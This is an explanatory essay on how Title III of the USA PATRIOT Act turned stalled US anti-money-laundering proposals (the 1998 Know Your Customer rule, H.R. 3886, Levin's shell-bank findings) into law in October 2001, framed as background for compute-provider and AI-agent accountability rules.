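# Title III of the USA PATRIOT Act: how a crisis turned stalled financial surveillance proposals into law, and what that implies for rules on computing power and AI agents

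## What is Title III, and what did US law already require before it?

Title III is the financial part of the USA PATRIOT Act, the US counter-terrorism law that President George W. Bush signed on 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September. Its more than forty sections require banks and other financial firms to find out more about their customers, especially those that are foreign banks, and to share more of that information with the government.

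In 2000, measures like those in Title III could not reach a floor vote in Congress. In October 2001, the Senate passed them 98 to 1 as part of the whole Act, which also included wiretapping powers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Money Laundering Abatement and Anti-Terrorist Financing Act of 2001*, several Congresses had examined the money-laundering laws, but no bill had enough support until September 11 drew attention to terrorist financing. That may well be right, but it doesn't explain why support was lacking before or how such a long text was ready so soon.

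People who draft rules for artificial intelligence study Title III because their own proposals are similar. Some would make compute providers, the firms that rent out computing power, identify their customers. Others would tie each AI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running code or making payments) to a responsible person or firm. The first idea takes its name, "know your customer" (KYC), from banking. Banks have decades of experience with customers who turn out to be acting for somebody else. Title III is also an example of a stalled proposal that became law within weeks of a disaster.

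### Dirty money and clean money

Carl Levin, the Democratic senator from Michigan who led the congressional inquiries into money laundering, defined it at a hearing in March 2001. A launderer moves the money from a drug sale, a bribe or a fraud through bank accounts or businesses until nothing links it to its source, so that he can spend it without awkward questions (Levin, 2001, *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*). The crime has already happened, and the launderer is hiding where the money came from.

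Terrorist financing funds a crime that has not yet happened. The money may come from a salary, a charity or a family business, and the sender has to hide its purpose. *Money Laundering and Terrorism*, a sceptical history from the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers, stresses that terrorist money, unlike drug money, often comes from legal sources and moves in smaller sums.

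At the trial over the bombings of the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, for example, an associate of Osama bin Laden testified that in the early 1990s he had received $250,000 by wire at a bank in Texas. The money came from a Sudanese bank in which bin Laden reportedly held a stake. The associate used it to buy an aeroplane, flew it to bin Laden and gave him the keys. Levin retold the story on 26 September 2001, at the hearing published as the Senate Banking Committee's *The Administration's National Money Laundering Strategy for 2001* (2002). On its face, the wire funded a real aeroplane purchase.

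The Justice Department saw no point in separate regimes for terrorism and other crime. In *Testimony of Michael Chertoff* (Chertoff 2001), the head of its Criminal Division said the government "can't differentiate between terrorism and organized crime and drug dealing". He had a point, since all three move money through the same banks. But in 2001 many of the checks on that money responded mainly to large amounts of cash, so the overlap was of limited help.

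### The law on 10 September 2001

Title III built on the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which restricts bank secrecy despite its name. The BSA requires financial firms to keep records and file reports with a "high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations", and it leaves the details to the Treasury. The oldest of these reports concern cash. According to *The USA PATRIOT Act*, a legal analysis for Congress (Doyle 2002), a bank must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, a traveller must report carrying more than $10,000 into or out of the country, and a business outside finance must tell the Internal Revenue Service when it takes more than $10,000 in cash.

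Banks did not take this very seriously at first. As late as 1984 they filed only a few hundred thousand cash reports a year, by the Federalist Society's count. In 1985 the Bank of Boston pleaded guilty to failing to report transactions worth $1.2 billion and paid a $500,000 fine, and in 1986 the number of reports reached 3.6 million. Launderers adapted too, by splitting deposits into sums below the threshold ("structuring", or "smurfing"), carrying cash over the border, or buying businesses that could plausibly deposit a lot of it.

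Until 1986 laundering was not a federal crime in its own right. The Money Laundering Control Act of that year made it one, and was the first law anywhere to do so according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Correspondent Banking* (2001), a report that Levin's staff published seven months before the attacks. The Act created two offences:

- 18 U.S.C. 1956 punishes anyone who knowingly puts the proceeds of certain listed crimes through a financial transaction in order to hide them, to promote another such crime, to evade tax or to avoid a report. It also covers moving funds into or out of the country to further a listed crime. The maximum sentence is twenty years.
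- 18 U.S.C. 1957 punishes anyone who knowingly handles more than $10,000 of criminal property in a monetary transaction.

So the criminal law already covered money sent to fund a future crime as well as money from a past one. A banker could not escape liability under section 1956 by deliberately avoiding the facts, because courts accept wilful blindness in place of knowledge.

Unlike cash reports, which are mechanical, the suspicious activity reports (SARs) that banks have had to file since April 1996 require judgement. These confidential reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), which the Treasury set up in 1990 to analyse such information. A bank must file one on any transaction of at least $5,000 if it suspects that the funds are illegal, or that the customer wants to disguise illegal funds or evade the BSA. It must also file if the transaction has no apparent lawful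 purpose, or is out of character for that customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation. The bank may not tip off the customer, and the law protects it from lawsuits over the report.

The hardest test to apply is whether a payment is out of character, because the bank must know what is normal for the customer. No regulation required banks to work that out in advance. Bank regulators proposed such a rule in 1998 but withdrew it within months.

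A report is also of little use if nobody acts on it. In a 1990s case that the Federalist Society describes, an aide to Mexico's former deputy attorney general made 24 cash deposits totaling more than $9 million at Texas Commerce Bank. The bank filed every report the law required and marked ten of the deposits as suspicious. Apparently no US agency acted on them at the time, although the government later went to court and kept $7.9 million as drug proceeds. More reports would not have helped in that case, and banks were filing many before Title III: about 52,000 SARs in 1996 and more than 279,000 between 1998 and 2000, on top of several million cash reports a year.

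The last part of the framework was not yet fully in effect. In 1994 Congress told the Treasury to set up a register of money transmitters, firms that send money for customers without being banks. FinCEN's regulations gave those firms until 31 December 2001 to register, more than three months after the attacks.

The Constitution did little to limit any of this. The Supreme Court had upheld both the BSA and the 1986 Act, and in *United States v. Miller* (1976) it held that the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches, does not protect a customer's bank records. Politics therefore largely determined how much banks had to collect and hand over.

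### One payment through New York

Most banks in the world have no branch in the United States, but their customers want to pay and receive dollars. These banks usually rely on a correspondent account, which is an account that one bank holds at another. A foreign bank's customers can use its correspondent account in New York to reach the American payment system. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations surveyed 20 banks in 2000 and found that 11 of them each moved over $50 billion a day in wire transfers in the United States.

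One of the chains investigators documented ran through Harris Bank International in New York. In 1998 the chain carried money for Hanover Bank, which handled millions of dollars connected with financial fraud that year. Suppose a Hanover customer wants to pay $60,000 to a seller in Chicago (the banks in the chain are real, but the sum and the seller are invented).

1. The customer gives Hanover the order. Hanover has no account in the United States. It keeps its dollars at Standard Bank in Jersey, so it passes the order on.
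2. Standard Bank takes $60,000 off Hanover's balance. Its own dollars are in its correspondent account at Harris, and it instructs Harris to pay.
3. Harris takes $60,000 off Standard Bank's balance and sends the sum to the seller's bank over one of the American wire systems.
4. The seller's bank credits the seller.

Banks send money across the Atlantic by changing account entries, without moving banknotes. When both accounts are at the same bank, the bank debits one and credits the other together, which *The Mechanisms of Wire Transfer* calls a book transfer. When the accounts are at different banks, wire systems link one bank's entries to the next bank's.

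Harris could see that Standard Bank, a longtime client, wanted to pay $60,000 to a particular account in Chicago, and whatever name Standard Bank had put on the order. Since 1996 a FinCEN regulation, the "travel rule", has required financial institutions to pass on certain information with a wire, as the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Correspondent Banking and “De-Risking” Issues* notes. But a bank can pass on only what it has received. Harris told the investigators that it did not ask its client banks about their own bank clients and had not known Hanover was using the account. It had no software to monitor the hundreds of millions of dollars it wired each day, so its staff checked account activity by hand.

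If Harris had asked, it would have found that Hanover was a shell bank, a bank with no physical presence in any country. (The term excludes the paper branches that large banks keep in places like the Cayman Islands, because those belong to a real institution.) Hanover had a licence from Antigua but operated mainly from its owner's home in Ireland. The Irish authorities did not know of this connection, and the Antiguan regulators never went to Ireland to look. According to the investigators, Harris would apparently have turned Hanover down as a direct client.

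Knowing the name of Hanover's customer might not have helped either. The beneficial owner of an account is the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whoever's name is on it. John Mathewson, who ran Guardian Bank in the Cayman Islands until the authorities closed it in 1995, told the investigators how he kept beneficial owners' names off accounts. For $8,000, a client got a ready-made company and its first year of management. One Guardian subsidiary appeared as the shareholder and another as the director, and the only document linking the client to the company stayed in the Cayman Islands under local secrecy law. Clients who wired money in were told to leave their names off the wire and phone the bank to say which account it was for. Guardian had over 1,000 clients, 95% of them from the United States by his estimate, but its American correspondent banks saw only one customer, Guardian.

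Mathewson had pleaded guilty to money laundering and was cooperating under a plea agreement, which is a reason for some caution. But he had also given prosecutors a year of the bank's computer records, which they used to convict several of his former clients. His bank closed before SARs and the travel rule took effect. It isn't obvious that either would have stopped him, since both depend on what the US bank knows or can see.

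The reporting duty therefore required almost nothing of Harris for the $60,000 payment. The sum was far above $5,000, but an ordinary transfer from a bank in Jersey gives little reason for suspicion, and no regulation obliged Harris to ask questions that might have raised any. In September 2000, a handbook from the Comptroller of the Currency, one of the federal bank regulators, advised banks to learn about a correspondent's business and its home jurisdiction. Most banks in the survey treated their checks on new correspondents as discretionary. Of the 17 banks that could say whether they had noticed possible laundering by correspondent clients between 1995 and 1999, seven had noticed none, while one had filed 564 SARs. Differences in clientele might explain part of that gap, but I doubt they explain all of it.

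Even when investigators traced criminal money to a correspondent account, they usually could not seize it. The balance legally belonged to the foreign bank, not to its depositors, so the government had to show that the bank had knowingly taken part in the crime. No other kind of account at a US bank had this protection.

It is hard to say how common all this was. The staff started from criminal cases and worked back to the banks involved, so their ten case histories show what was possible but not how often it happened. The staff also worked for a senator who wanted legislation. The survey is less affected by how cases were selected, but it relies on banks' own reports, and two banks changed their answers after the staff confronted them with accounts they had said they would not open.

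### The firms that the rules hardly reached

The existing rules on reporting suspicious activity were written with banks in mind. Stockbrokers, commodity traders, investment companies and insurers handled very large sums, but most had no general duty to report suspicious customers. At the hearing of 26 September, the committee's chairman, Paul Sarbanes, read out a *Washington Post* editorial that called for extending the duty to brokers, insurers "and even casinos", and noted that Europe already had broader requirements. Regulators could see even less of informal money-transfer networks, which settle payments between dealers in different countries with little or no use of banks.

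The Federalist Society describes how criminals responded to the existing rules during the 1990s by shifting from banks to currency exchanges, front companies and smuggling, with one estimate of $50 billion a year in cash carried over the border. It takes this as evidence that the rules were futile. The shift could equally mean that the rules worked where they applied and that the problem was the gaps in their coverage. The figures don't show which explanation is right.

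The Treasury could have closed some of these gaps without a new act of Congress. Doyle observes that it already had considerable authority to impose record-keeping and reporting duties on financial institutions generally, and could require them to run anti-money-laundering programmes with a compliance officer, staff training and an independent audit. It had used that power on banks but not on most other institutions.

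## Why did stricter rules fail between 1998 and mid-2001?

Bank regulators moved first, using powers they already had. On 7 December 1998, the four federal agencies that supervise banks and savings institutions published nearly identical drafts of a "Know Your Customer" rule. It would have filled the gap in the 1996 SAR duty by making banks work out in advance what was normal for each customer. The agencies were also reacting to a scandal. *Banking's Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rules* (Murphy, 2001), a paper for Congress, notes that the drafts followed revelations about Citibank's private bank, which served wealthy clients. Raúl Salinas, the brother of a former Mexican president, had used it to move large sums from Mexico to Swiss banks.

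### The "Know Your Customer" rule

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state-chartered banks. Its draft, FDIC (1998), gave each of those banks until 1 April 2000 to adopt a written programme with the approval of its board. Under the programme the bank would:

1. establish who each new customer really is, and recheck existing customers if it had reason to doubt their identity;
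2. find out where the customer's money comes from;
3. work out which transactions are normal for that customer;
4. watch the account for transactions that don't fit;
5. decide whether to file a SAR on them.

Suppose an account receives a salary of $3,000 a month and little else, and then $40,000 arrives from abroad. The 1996 duty required the bank to report the payment if the bank noticed it and could find no reasonable explanation. The draft rule would also have required the bank to have a system for noticing such payments.

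The draft's definition of a customer included anyone on whose behalf an account existed, such as the beneficiary of a trust or the controlling shareholder of a closely held company. On paper, this covered the people behind the ready-made companies John Mathewson sold in the Cayman Islands, at least when those companies banked directly in the United States.

The agencies thought they were asking for little. Under the proposal, banks could sort customers into risk groups and write their own procedures, and they didn't have to send questionnaires to every existing customer. Richard Small of the Federal Reserve, who wrote the proposal, told reporters that it only formalised and merged existing rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FDIC Set to Drop Anti-Money-Laundering Plan*. Congress had shown no alarm, and Murphy records that earlier in 1998 the House had passed a bill that would have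 ordered the Treasury to issue such rules.

The FDIC conceded that the information, "if misused, could result in an invasion of a customer's privacy". In the introduction to its proposed rule, it said it expected banks to collect only what they needed and to use it only for compliance. But the text of the rule that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) proposed for national banks did not limit what a bank could do with the information.

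Opposition to the proposed "Know Your Customer" rule came from groups that seldom worked together. The American Civil Liberties Union ran a campaign against it and later reprinted a magazine's description of a "left-right-center alliance". A lawyer from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, testified against the proposal at a House hearing on 4 March 1999 (Singleton 1999, *"Know Your Customer" as Incoherent Privacy Policy*). The Libertarian Party generated the most comments to regulators. On 17 February it opened a website that explained the rule, sent visitors' objections directly to the FDIC and let them forward the page to friends. The party's *Know Your Customer regulation is wounded* (1999) reports that the site produced 171,268 comments in under three weeks.

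The FDIC's *Minimum Security Devices and Procedures and Bank Secrecy Act Compliance* (1999) reports that the agency received 254,394 comments on its proposed Know Your Customer rule, of which 105 were in favour. Its previous record for a proposed rule was about 3,000, judging by American Banker's *Know Your Customer Had Its Fans*. A reporter for that newspaper read the letters filed as support, found only 72, and noticed that tired staff had misfiled at least two hostile ones. One was from the editor of a Caribbean property newsletter, who thanked the FDIC for the readers who now planned to emigrate. The OCC counted over 16,000 comments, nearly all of them opposed.

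Comments sent through one party's website are not a representative sample of public opinion. The party also had a reason to claim as many as it could, since each came from a potential donor. American Banker's *Privacy Advocates Make Hay From Failed Laundering Rule* quotes the party's spokesman on how valuable the list of names was. If the party's figure is right, some 83,000 people still sent comments to the FDIC by other routes, many times the old record.

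In early March the Senate voted 88 to 0 to express support for a measure directing the regulators to drop the rule, sponsored by Republicans Phil Gramm of Texas and Wayne Allard of Colorado. Democrats blocked a vote on adopting the measure, so it had no legal force, but the House Banking Committee amended a large financial services bill to cancel the rule. A year earlier the House had been willing to require such rules. Since then, constituents had heard of the idea, while members' own views of money laundering had probably not changed.

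Donna Tanoue, who chaired the FDIC, said, "The public has spoken very loudly and clearly." On 23 March 1999 all four agencies abandoned the proposed "Know Your Customer" rule in a joint statement (Federal Reserve, *Proposed "Know Your Customer" Rule*, 1999).

Regulators still supported the practice after withdrawing the rule. In its withdrawal notice, *"Know Your Customer" Requirements* (1999), the OCC said that banks should still identify their customers and watch for illegal conduct, and that most national banks already had policies for doing so. Murphy adds that, after laundering investigations, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York put several international banks under requirements much like those in the withdrawn rule. The campaign stopped a uniform duty enforceable against every bank, so a bank that had never followed the practice and had not been caught could carry on as before.

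### The Clinton administration's bill

The next attempt to tighten the rules concerned foreign money. In August 1999 the public learned that federal investigators were examining billions of dollars of suspicious origin that had passed through the Bank of New York. The House Banking Committee's *International Counter-Money Laundering and Foreign Anticorruption Act of 2000* (2000) puts the total at $7 billion, much of it routed through offshore secrecy havens. The central figures pleaded guilty and admitted using banks registered on remote South Pacific islands as fronts for moving money out of Russia. One of the islands was Nauru, which had 10,850 people. A deputy chairman of Russia's central bank estimated that in 1998 $70 billion had gone from Russian banks to banks chartered there.

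The committee's chairman, the Iowa Republican Jim Leach, and its senior Democrat, John LaFalce, introduced a bill that September. In March 2000 the administration proposed its own version, which became H.R. 3886. Deputy Treasury Secretary Eizenstat (2000) explained in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Stuart Eizenstat House Committee on Banking and Financial Services* that the Treasury had two tools against a country that sheltered launderers, with "nothing of practical utility in between". It could publish an advisory asking banks to pay attention, but this required nothing of them. Or the president could declare a national emergency and block trade and finance with the target, which would also harm legitimate businesses.

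The bill filled the space with five special measures, the device that later became section 311 of Title III. Once the Treasury secretary had found a foreign country, a foreign bank or a class of transactions to be "of primary money laundering concern", he could order US banks to:

1. keep records of the transactions involved, or report them;
2. find out the beneficial owners of accounts held by foreigners;
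3. identify the customers of a foreign bank who use its payable-through account, an account that lets them bank in the United States almost as if they were the US bank's own customers;
4. identify the customers whose payments pass through a foreign bank's correspondent account;
5. refuse or close such accounts, or accept conditions on them.

The $60,000 payment that Hanover Bank's customer sent through Standard Bank and Harris shows how the bill would have worked. The secretary could have made a finding against Hanover alone, then ordered Harris either to identify each Hanover customer whose money came through Standard Bank's account or to stop handling such payments. Harris would not have had to change anything for its other clients. The withdrawn rule, by contrast, would have applied to every ordinary depositor in the country, and Eizenstat took care to tell the committee that he had no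 plan to bring it back.

Before the vote, the sponsors softened the bill for the banks. The Treasury could demand only "reasonable and practicable" steps to find beneficial owners, and had to consider what a measure would cost. Ron Paul of Texas and three other Republicans won a seat for a privacy advocate on the Treasury's advisory group for the BSA. They had also wanted Congress to call for removing the words "know your customer" from the examiners' manuals, but Tom Campbell, the California Republican who offered the amendment, withdrew that part. On 8 June 2000 the committee approved the bill 31 to 1, with Paul voting against it. Campbell voted for the bill and then signed Paul's dissent.

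Leach was "reasonably optimistic" that the full House would pass the bill, according to American Banker's *House Panel OKs Laundering Bill*, and some observers thought the Senate might fold it into an end-of-session package. Neither chamber voted on it. Gramm, who now chaired the Senate Banking Committee, said of the bill that autumn, "I think the clock's run out on that." AP's *Money Laundering Measure Near Dead* reports heavy lobbying by bankers, "especially from Texas", and Leach complained of "quiet but effective interest-group opposition".

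Senator John Kerry of Massachusetts had his own Senate bill, S. 2972. American Banker's *Laundering Measures Suddenly a Priority*, from the summer of 2001, mentions a Senate bill, apparently this one, that "ran into adamant Republican opposition and died in committee".

Gramm did not control the House calendar, so the same article oversimplifies when it says he "single-handedly killed" the legislation. American Banker's *Action on Legislation* (2000) reports that Eizenstat blamed the Republican leaders of both chambers. The House leaders may have seen no point in voting on a bill that Gramm would block, or they may have disliked it themselves. The Congressional Research Service later explained that no bill had enough support, which is hard to test without a floor vote, though the one committee that voted clearly supported the legislation.

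### Four kinds of objection

Privacy objections did the most damage to the 1998 rule. The rule's defenders could reply that banks already had to spot unusual payments, and that the Supreme Court had ruled in 1976 that customers had no constitutional claim to their bank records. But the agencies never answered the critics' practical point that a bank required to build a profile of each customer also has information it can sell. The dissent on H.R. 3886, signed by Paul, Campbell, Bob Barr and Walter Jones, quotes a letter in which a compliance software firm urged banks to "sell aggressively while complying with numerous regulations". A clause limiting the use of the data would have answered that point, but not the older and deeper objection to the government seeing the data at all.

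The complaint about cost came mainly from banks. The FDIC's notice lists their objections to the 1998 rule, including that it would be very costly, especially for small banks, and that it was redundant because banks already knew their customers. These two objections are compatible, because a small-town banker may know everyone who comes in and still have to pay for the written programme, the annual training, the independent testing and the files that an examiner may demand within 48 hours. Christopher Williston of the Independent Bankers Association of Texas used the same argument against H.R. 3886 in 2000, saying that his members near the border were already filing numerous reports on suspicious customers.

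Banks also pointed out that customers would go elsewhere if the 1998 rule covered only banks. The FDIC had discussed a similar rule with the regulators of stockbrokers, but nobody had proposed one.

The Congressional Budget Office estimated that H.R. 3886 would cost the government about $2 million a year. It expected the cost to private firms to stay below $109 million a year, the legal threshold for a significant burden, but said it could not be confident because the cost depended on how often the Treasury used its powers. The dissenters focused on the existing law, the BSA, and put its burden at $110 million a year. They attributed about 95% of that to nearly 13 million cash reports, which works out to roughly $8 a report. They also cited Lawrence Lindsey, a former governor of the Federal Reserve, for the claim that fewer than one cash report in 100,000 was ever used in a laundering conviction.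 At that rate, fewer than 130 of a year's reports would be used in one.

The figure leaves out reports that gave investigators a lead without ending in a conviction, but it is still remarkable. It supports raising the $10,000 threshold, which Congress had never adjusted for inflation and which the dissenters wanted to raise. It has much less bearing on H.R. 3886, which left the threshold unchanged.

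Gramm said he objected to the discretion the bill gave the executive branch. In June 2000 his spokeswoman said the bill gave the administration too much power to demand information about people only suspected of a crime. In the autumn he called it "too much power to give the secretary of the Treasury". The dissenters agreed, and added that the power covered transactions of any size.

The bill's text largely supports these objections. The secretary needed only "reasonable grounds", could act by order, and had to tell Congress within ten days after acting. He had to consult other officials first, but they had no veto, and the measures had no expiry date. The sponsors hardly disputed any of this, and the bill's statement of purposes includes giving the secretary "broad discretionary authority". Eizenstat defended this discretion by arguing that fixed penalties would apply automatically even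 where diplomacy or some larger national interest called for restraint. That is a good reason to let the secretary hold back, but a weaker one to let him act with so few checks.

Outsiders can't know whether principle or the bankers in his state influenced Gramm more. He had sponsored the measure against the 1998 rule, so his suspicion of this kind of regulation was at least consistent.

The last objection concerned tax competition, the freedom of small countries to attract money with low taxes. The dissenters accused two international bodies of using laundering as a pretext for attacking tax havens: the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets anti-laundering standards. They asked why Caribbean and Pacific islands were pressured while Israel, which had no anti-laundering law, got a "free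 pass".

The dissenters' general charge had some basis. H.R. 3886 listed special tax advantages for non-residents and a reputation as a tax haven among the factors the secretary had to weigh. Eizenstat told the committee that he would work with the OECD on its list of tax havens, since the same places were often used for money laundering. But the dissenters' example was wrong. The task force drew up its blacklist of 15 uncooperative countries and territories that same June, and AP's list of the names includes Israel, Russia and the Philippines. Barbados, whose prime minister the dissenters quoted on "institutional imperialism", is not on it.

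A mass public campaign over privacy defeated the rule. The bill was narrower and drew no comparable protest, but organised bankers wanted it stopped, and a few senior legislators could do that by leaving it off the calendar.

### The new administration and Levin's report

Prospects for stricter rules looked even worse in January 2001, when George W. Bush became president and Gramm still chaired the Senate Banking Committee. In a press release on 22 January, Gramm set out an agenda for the new Congress that included export controls, securities fees, bankruptcy and the design of American coins, but not money laundering (Senate Banking Committee, 2001).

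Two of Bush's economic officials were openly sceptical. Paul O'Neill, the Treasury secretary, announced a wide review of enforcement. According to American Banker, he also seemed to hint that cash reports and SARs were hardly worth the effort. Two Democrats, Paul Sarbanes of Maryland and Charles Schumer of New York, wrote to him that they were "disturbed" by signs that the Treasury was weakening a longstanding policy. Lindsey, the source of the dissenters' figure on convictions, was now the president's chief economic adviser. He had warned in a 1999 newspaper article that the government's measures could lead to "Orwellian" surveillance.

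Meanwhile, Levin kept collecting evidence. His staff on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations first examined private banking, with hearings in November 1999, and then spent a year on correspondent accounts. In September 2001, he said that three years of work had produced three sets of hearings, two long reports and a five-volume record (Levin 2001, *Statement by Senator Carl Levin*).

The report on correspondent banking came out on 5 February 2001 and cited four of the country's six largest banks for lax controls, according to the BBC's *US Banks Lax on Dirty Money* (2001). Levin said that the US banks had been "at best, asleep at the switch", as quoted by International Information Programs (2001), a US government information service. He promised a bill that would bar US banks from opening correspondent accounts for shell banks and, according to American Banker's *Bill Eyes Foreign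 Banks Accounts*, let the authorities seize money held in foreign banks' accounts.

Even without a new law, the report had led to the closing of some of the offshore banks it described by the time of the March hearings, according to a wire story, the Media Awareness Project's *Money-Laundering Proposals Denounced*. The Treasury official who testified, a few weeks into a new administration, said only that his department was looking at Levin's recommendations "very carefully" and that it was too early to say more. Levin's party was in the minority, so he could investigate and publish but could not get a bill through Gramm's committee. Kerry and LaFalce also reintroduced versions of H.R. 3886 that year.

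### The thaw

In June a Republican senator left his party and the Democrats took control of the Senate. Sarbanes, who had signed the letter of concern to O'Neill, replaced Gramm as chairman of the Banking Committee. According to American Banker, the outlook then changed dramatically within a few months.

On 18 July O'Neill told Levin's subcommittee that the administration was "committed to aggressive enforcement" of the laundering laws, and named this the top priority of his new under secretary for enforcement. Michael Chertoff of the Justice Department said at the same hearing that some of the laws needed updating. In August Attorney General John Ashcroft asked Congress to create new crimes. They included smuggling cash in bulk, which a House Republican had tried to add to H.R. 3886 the year before, and laundering the proceeds of a serious crime committed in any country. Eizenstat, who had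 left office, thought the subject was coming out of "the deep freeze".

But O'Neill had promised to enforce existing law, and Ashcroft wanted more powers for prosecutors. American Banker does not report either of them endorsing new duties for banks or the Treasury powers in H.R. 3886, the subjects of the fights in 1999 and 2000. John Byrne, counsel for the American Bankers Association, made the same distinction, saying that bringing more cases against launderers "doesn't trouble us". Some bankers still objected to anything that might add to their paperwork. The change of chairman probably mattered more for the banking provisions than the change of tone, because Sarbanes wanted to put a bill before the committee and now had the power to do so.

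On 3 August Levin introduced S. 1371, the *Money Laundering Abatement Act* (U.S. Senate, 2001). The bill lists five co-sponsors: the Democrats Sarbanes and Bill Nelson, and the Republicans Charles Grassley, Jon Kyl and Mike DeWine.

Many of the clauses in S. 1371 matched something in Levin's case histories. The bill prohibited correspondent accounts for offshore shell banks such as Hanover. It required records of who owned the accounts held in the name of foreign entities, and closer checks on foreigners who used private banking. It also allowed prosecutors to seize money in a foreign bank's account in the United States. Almost everything in H.R. 3886 had depended on a decision by the Treasury secretary, but S. 1371 wrote the ban on shell banks into the statute itself. This reduced the executive discretion that Gramm had objected to, but it also gave banks less room to negotiate.

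In a paper updated on 31 August, Murphy judged international money laundering the banking-secrecy issue "likeliest to command attention" in that Congress. The House still had the Republican majority that had let H.R. 3886 die. Nobody seemed to know what Lindsey would advise the president. One observer told American Banker, "I don't know if Larry Lindsey is on board, but everybody else is." Sarbanes planned to hold hearings on the bill in September.

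## How did the rules become law within 45 days of the attacks?

Sarbanes had planned his hearing on money laundering for 12 September 2001. The attacks the day before delayed it by two weeks, and by then hardly anyone in Congress would openly oppose a money laundering bill. The disputes over the next month were about which bill would include the rules and how much discretion the rules would leave banks.

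| Date in 2001 | Step | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October | Senate Banking Committee approves its money-laundering bill, S. 1511 | unanimous |
| 11 October | House Financial Services Committee approves its own, H.R. 3004 | 62–1 |
| 11 October | Senate passes S. 1510, an anti-terrorism bill that now includes the Banking Committee's text | 96–1 |
| 17 October | House passes H.R. 3004 | 412–1 |
| 24 October | House passes H.R. 3162, which combines anti-terrorism and money-laundering rules | 357–66 |
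| 25 October | Senate passes H.R. 3162 unchanged | 98–1 |

President Bush signed H.R. 3162 on 26 October. Some news reports of the earlier votes differ by a day from the Congressional Record, the official transcript of debates. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress Poised to OK Money Laundering Bill* puts the first Senate vote on 12 October instead of the 11th, and the U.S. State Department's *House Passes Anti-Money Laundering Measure 412-1* (2001) puts the House vote on the 16th instead of the 17th.

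### The first three weeks

On 18 September LaFalce and Kerry wrote to Bush to urge bolder steps. They reminded him that their bill, H.R. 1114 in the House and S. 398 in the Senate, was ready and that a House committee had overwhelmingly approved it the year before. According to CU Times, a trade newspaper for credit unions, they also asked for an emergency meeting of the G-7 countries and the Financial Action Task Force, and for sanctions on any country that had let terrorists use its financial system "through neglect or design". They wrote that the attacks could not have happened unless the terrorists had moved money through the global financial system. That is true, since the hijackers needed money for fares and rent, but it doesn't show that either bill would have stopped them.

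The next day Attorney General John Ashcroft gave congressional leaders the administration's draft of an anti-terrorism law. Patrick Leahy of Vermont, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee and negotiated over the draft, later listed ten ways Congress had improved on it. The second was "We added money laundering", according to the Congressional Record's *USA PATRIOT Act of 2001* (2001). Meanwhile, on 24 September, Bush froze the assets of 27 groups and individuals using emergency powers he already had, the harsher of the two tools Eizenstat had described in 2000.

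At the hearing on 26 September, Gramm took a new position on the Treasury powers he had blocked. "I believe that power is needed to take action," he said. But he had conditions, and the transcript published by the Senate Banking Committee records them in some detail:

- If the government froze the account of a "Bobby bin Loden from Iraan, Texas" by mistake, he should get a prompt chance to say so, and compensation if his business had suffered.
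- If the Treasury acted against a country's banks (his example was France), it should have to produce findings that the other side could challenge in court. If the findings were secret, a judge should at least see them in private.
- The Treasury should act by regulation, so that people could comment first, and not by order.

These were much the same objections as in 2000, but Gramm now offered them as terms for a bill he expected to pass.

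The House started a week later. Michael Oxley, an Ohio Republican, had succeeded Leach as chairman of what was now the Financial Services Committee. At a hearing on 3 October, he and LaFalce announced a bill. LaFalce was pleased that the draft included the bill he and Leach had taken through committee in 2000. In the House Financial Services Committee's *Dismantling the Financial Infrastructure of Global Terrorism* (2002), Oxley says he is not convinced that the existing laws suit terrorist financing, because they seem designed for crimes that make a lot of money. He promised not to "throw in the legislative kitchen sink for no clear purpose". But the bill that reached the floor two weeks later also raised sentences for counterfeiters, allowed the Treasury to print banknotes for other countries and ordered a study of how banks process cheques.

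The Senate Banking Committee approved its anti-money laundering bill on 4 October, eight days after its hearing. McConnell (2001), in *Senate Banking Committee Advances Anti-Money Laundering Bill*, reports that the vote was unanimous, so Gramm did not oppose the bill. It contained much of what Levin and Grassley had proposed in August. It also opened the Treasury's BSA advisory group to organisations that defend financial privacy, a concession that Paul and his allies had won in the House bill of 2000.

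### One bill or two

The Senate's leaders put the committee's text into S. 1510, their anti-terrorism bill. Ashcroft had urged them to hurry, so they bypassed the Judiciary Committee and took the bill straight to the floor. The Congressional Record (2001) for 11 October shows that debate was limited to four hours, plus 40 minutes for each of four amendments from Russell Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat worried about surveillance. A committee had at least held a hearing and a vote on the banking rules, so they were among the better-examined parts of the bill.

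On 12 October the House passed its own anti-terrorism bill, based largely on the Senate's. House leaders left out the Senate's money-laundering text because they wanted to deal with that subject separately, in H.R. 3004.

Putting the banking rules in the same bill mattered because the administration was pressing hard for new surveillance powers, and anyone who wanted those powers had to accept the banking rules too. As a separate bill, the rules would have needed their own negotiations between the House and Senate, and Bush could have signed the anti-terrorism bill before those finished. Much of the pressure to pass the rules would then have gone, and they could have failed as H.R. 3886 had in 2000.

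Levin told reporters on 16 October that the separation "could be the death warrant for strong anti-money-laundering legislation". Sarbanes saw room for "a lot of mischief" if the two chambers negotiated over a stand-alone bill, as Gordon (2001) reported for the Associated Press. Their ally Tom Daschle of South Dakota, the Democratic majority leader, controlled what the Senate voted on. He had already said the Senate would "not support a counterterrorism bill that does not have money laundering provisions", according to HeraldNet's *Senate anti-terrorism bill gains momentum*.

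Accounts differ on why House leaders wanted two bills. The New York Times' *House Adopts Terrorism Bill That Limits Flow of Cash* (2001) attributes it largely to committee rivalries. Leahy suspected that the administration and House Republican leaders were trying to push the Senate into accepting a bill without strong money-laundering rules. But the Wall Street Journal's *Setting Stage for Conflict With Senate, House Passes Money-Laundering Bill* (2001) reports that Bush favoured a single bill.

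The House leaders gave way within about a week, which suggests that they did not care much about keeping the bills apart. On 17 October Sarbanes already described them as "amenable to inclusion". Levin's fear was still reasonable, because some of the same people had let the earlier bill die. It is impossible to know whether H.R. 3004 would have died as a separate bill, given how many members had voted for it.

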